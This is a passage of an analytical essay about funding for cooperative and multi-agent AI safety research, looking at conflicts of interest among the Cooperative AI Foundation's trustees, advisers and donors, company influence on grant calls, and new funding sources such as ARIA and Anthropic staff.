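This defence explains how funding became concentrated, but it is a weaker reason to keep it concentrated now that the subject is popular. Applications to the training programme MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and still published the criticism, which counts against the idea that funders silence dissent. However, an organisation whose whole budget depended on one research result might be less willing to publish such criticism.

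### Donor, trustee, adviser, grantee

The Cooperative AI Foundation uses effective altruism's tests for choosing projects, but most of its trustees and advisers come from universities and AI companies. It is insular in another way, since five of the six people who wrote the 2021 *Nature* commentary calling for a science of cooperative AI are on its list of trustees and advisers from late 2025. Several people on the list also had a second role relevant to funding.

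| Person | Role at the foundation | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Clifton | Trustee | Grantmaking officer at the donor, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel | Trustees | Google DeepMind |
| Eric Horvitz | Trustee | Chief scientific officer at Microsoft |
| Vincent Conitzer | Adviser | Heads the laboratory that received $3.5 million from the foundation and its donor |
| Jakob Foerster | Adviser | Heads the Oxford laboratory where a $200,000 grant supported a researcher |
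| Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques | Advisers | Google DeepMind |
| Noam Brown | Adviser | OpenAI |

None of this shows that the foundation made a bad grant. Conitzer and Foerster were obvious people to support, and they may have become advisers only after the money arrived. A young field has few experts, so a foundation that barred everyone with a connection would have to rely on reviewers who knew less. Clifton has one vote in six, but his employer supplies most of the income, so the other trustees have good reason to listen to him.

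The Cooperative AI Foundation lets advisers, affiliates and contractors apply for its grants. It handles these applications under its conflict-of-interest policies and says that external reviewers "will play an important role" in assessing them. This is sensible if the reviewers are independent, but in a field this small, a reviewer from outside the foundation may still be the applicant's former student or may hope for a grant next year. Kochi described the same difficulty in malaria research. Economists who study price-fixing, or specialists in computer security, could judge many of these proposals without depending on the foundation's goodwill.

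The Cooperative AI Foundation has also changed who decides on grants. In 2024 its advisers sat on a committee that recommended grants to the trustees, partly to avoid the bias that can arise when very few people decide. But the foundation found that the advisers had other priorities. Different people attended each round, so nobody learned from earlier decisions or had to answer for them. In 2025 staff took over the decisions and final recommendations. Advisers still see the shortlist and the proposed decisions, and can make their own recommendations.

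The change removes one conflict of interest, since potential applicants have less power over their rivals' applications. It also makes mistakes more consistent. A committee with changing members might reject a kind of project in March and accept it in September, while the same few staff will probably reject it both times. However, the staff are also better placed to notice that they were wrong. The trustees could see how this works in practice by recording how often advisers disagree with staff and what happens to the disputed proposals.

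### What the companies contribute

Three of the six trustees on that list worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and four of the seven advisers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Google is also involved in the 2026 joint call through two of the five partners and one of the three documents that inspired it. Schmidt Sciences runs the selection process, which somewhat separates Google from the decisions.

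Companies have early knowledge of what agents can do and experience of how they fail, neither of which a charity can buy. Their interests overlap a good deal with the public's, since a company that sells agents does not want them to be cheated. The interests diverge when a result would embarrass the company or lead to costly rules. The call invites researchers to test A2A, a communication protocol that Google created. A grant to a team that expected to find serious flaws in A2A would be good evidence of independence. If nobody wins such a grant, outsiders will not know whether the reviewers rejected such a proposal or nobody submitted one.

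AI research as a whole offers some evidence of how company money affects a field. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences for acknowledged funding. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

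Gnewuch and colleagues also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. The preference was small, about 2% more than for other kinds of funding, and could reflect quality rather than favoritism if companies pay for much of the best work on large models. The data end before most of today's AI agents existed. They also exclude research by companies' own staff unless the paper acknowledges company funding. Companies' influence on this field's topics is therefore probably larger than a count of grants would suggest.

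### Is new money spreading the decisions?

The original donor now provides a smaller share of the field's funding than it once did. ARIA's programme of nearly £50 million is worth more than four times the $15 million that launched the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the UK AI Security Institute funds some related work in game theory. Because ARIA answers to a government and has its own view of what is needed, it could support a researcher the foundation had rejected. A British researcher in multi-agent safety had more places to apply for funding in 2026 than in 2021.

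The number of independent decisions has grown more slowly. The joint call had five partners, but applicants faced one list of exclusions and one selection process. In the example with ten researchers, this is closer to five funders with the same adviser. Pooling money makes sense for testbeds that nobody could build on a small grant. For smaller exploratory projects, each partner could reserve some money for a proposal the others had turned down.

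The largest new source of funding may be the staff of AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees own shares. The company was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. If its staff together owned just 1% of that and gave away a tenth of their shares, they would donate $380 million, about 25 times the commitment that launched the Cooperative AI Foundation. As of December 2026, it was too early to tell how much of the staff's giving would reach multi-agent safety.

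These donors will differ in their views, and some may fund work hostile to their employer. But their fortunes depend on the company's share price, and many of them learned about AI risk from the same colleagues. An organisation that tests Anthropic's agents would be taking a risk if most of its budget came from Anthropic shareholders, even if no donor ever complained about a result. Many new donors will also want professional advice on where to give. If they all hire the advisers who already guide the field's existing funders, a researcher those advisers once rejected will have nobody new to ask for funding, even though much more money is available.
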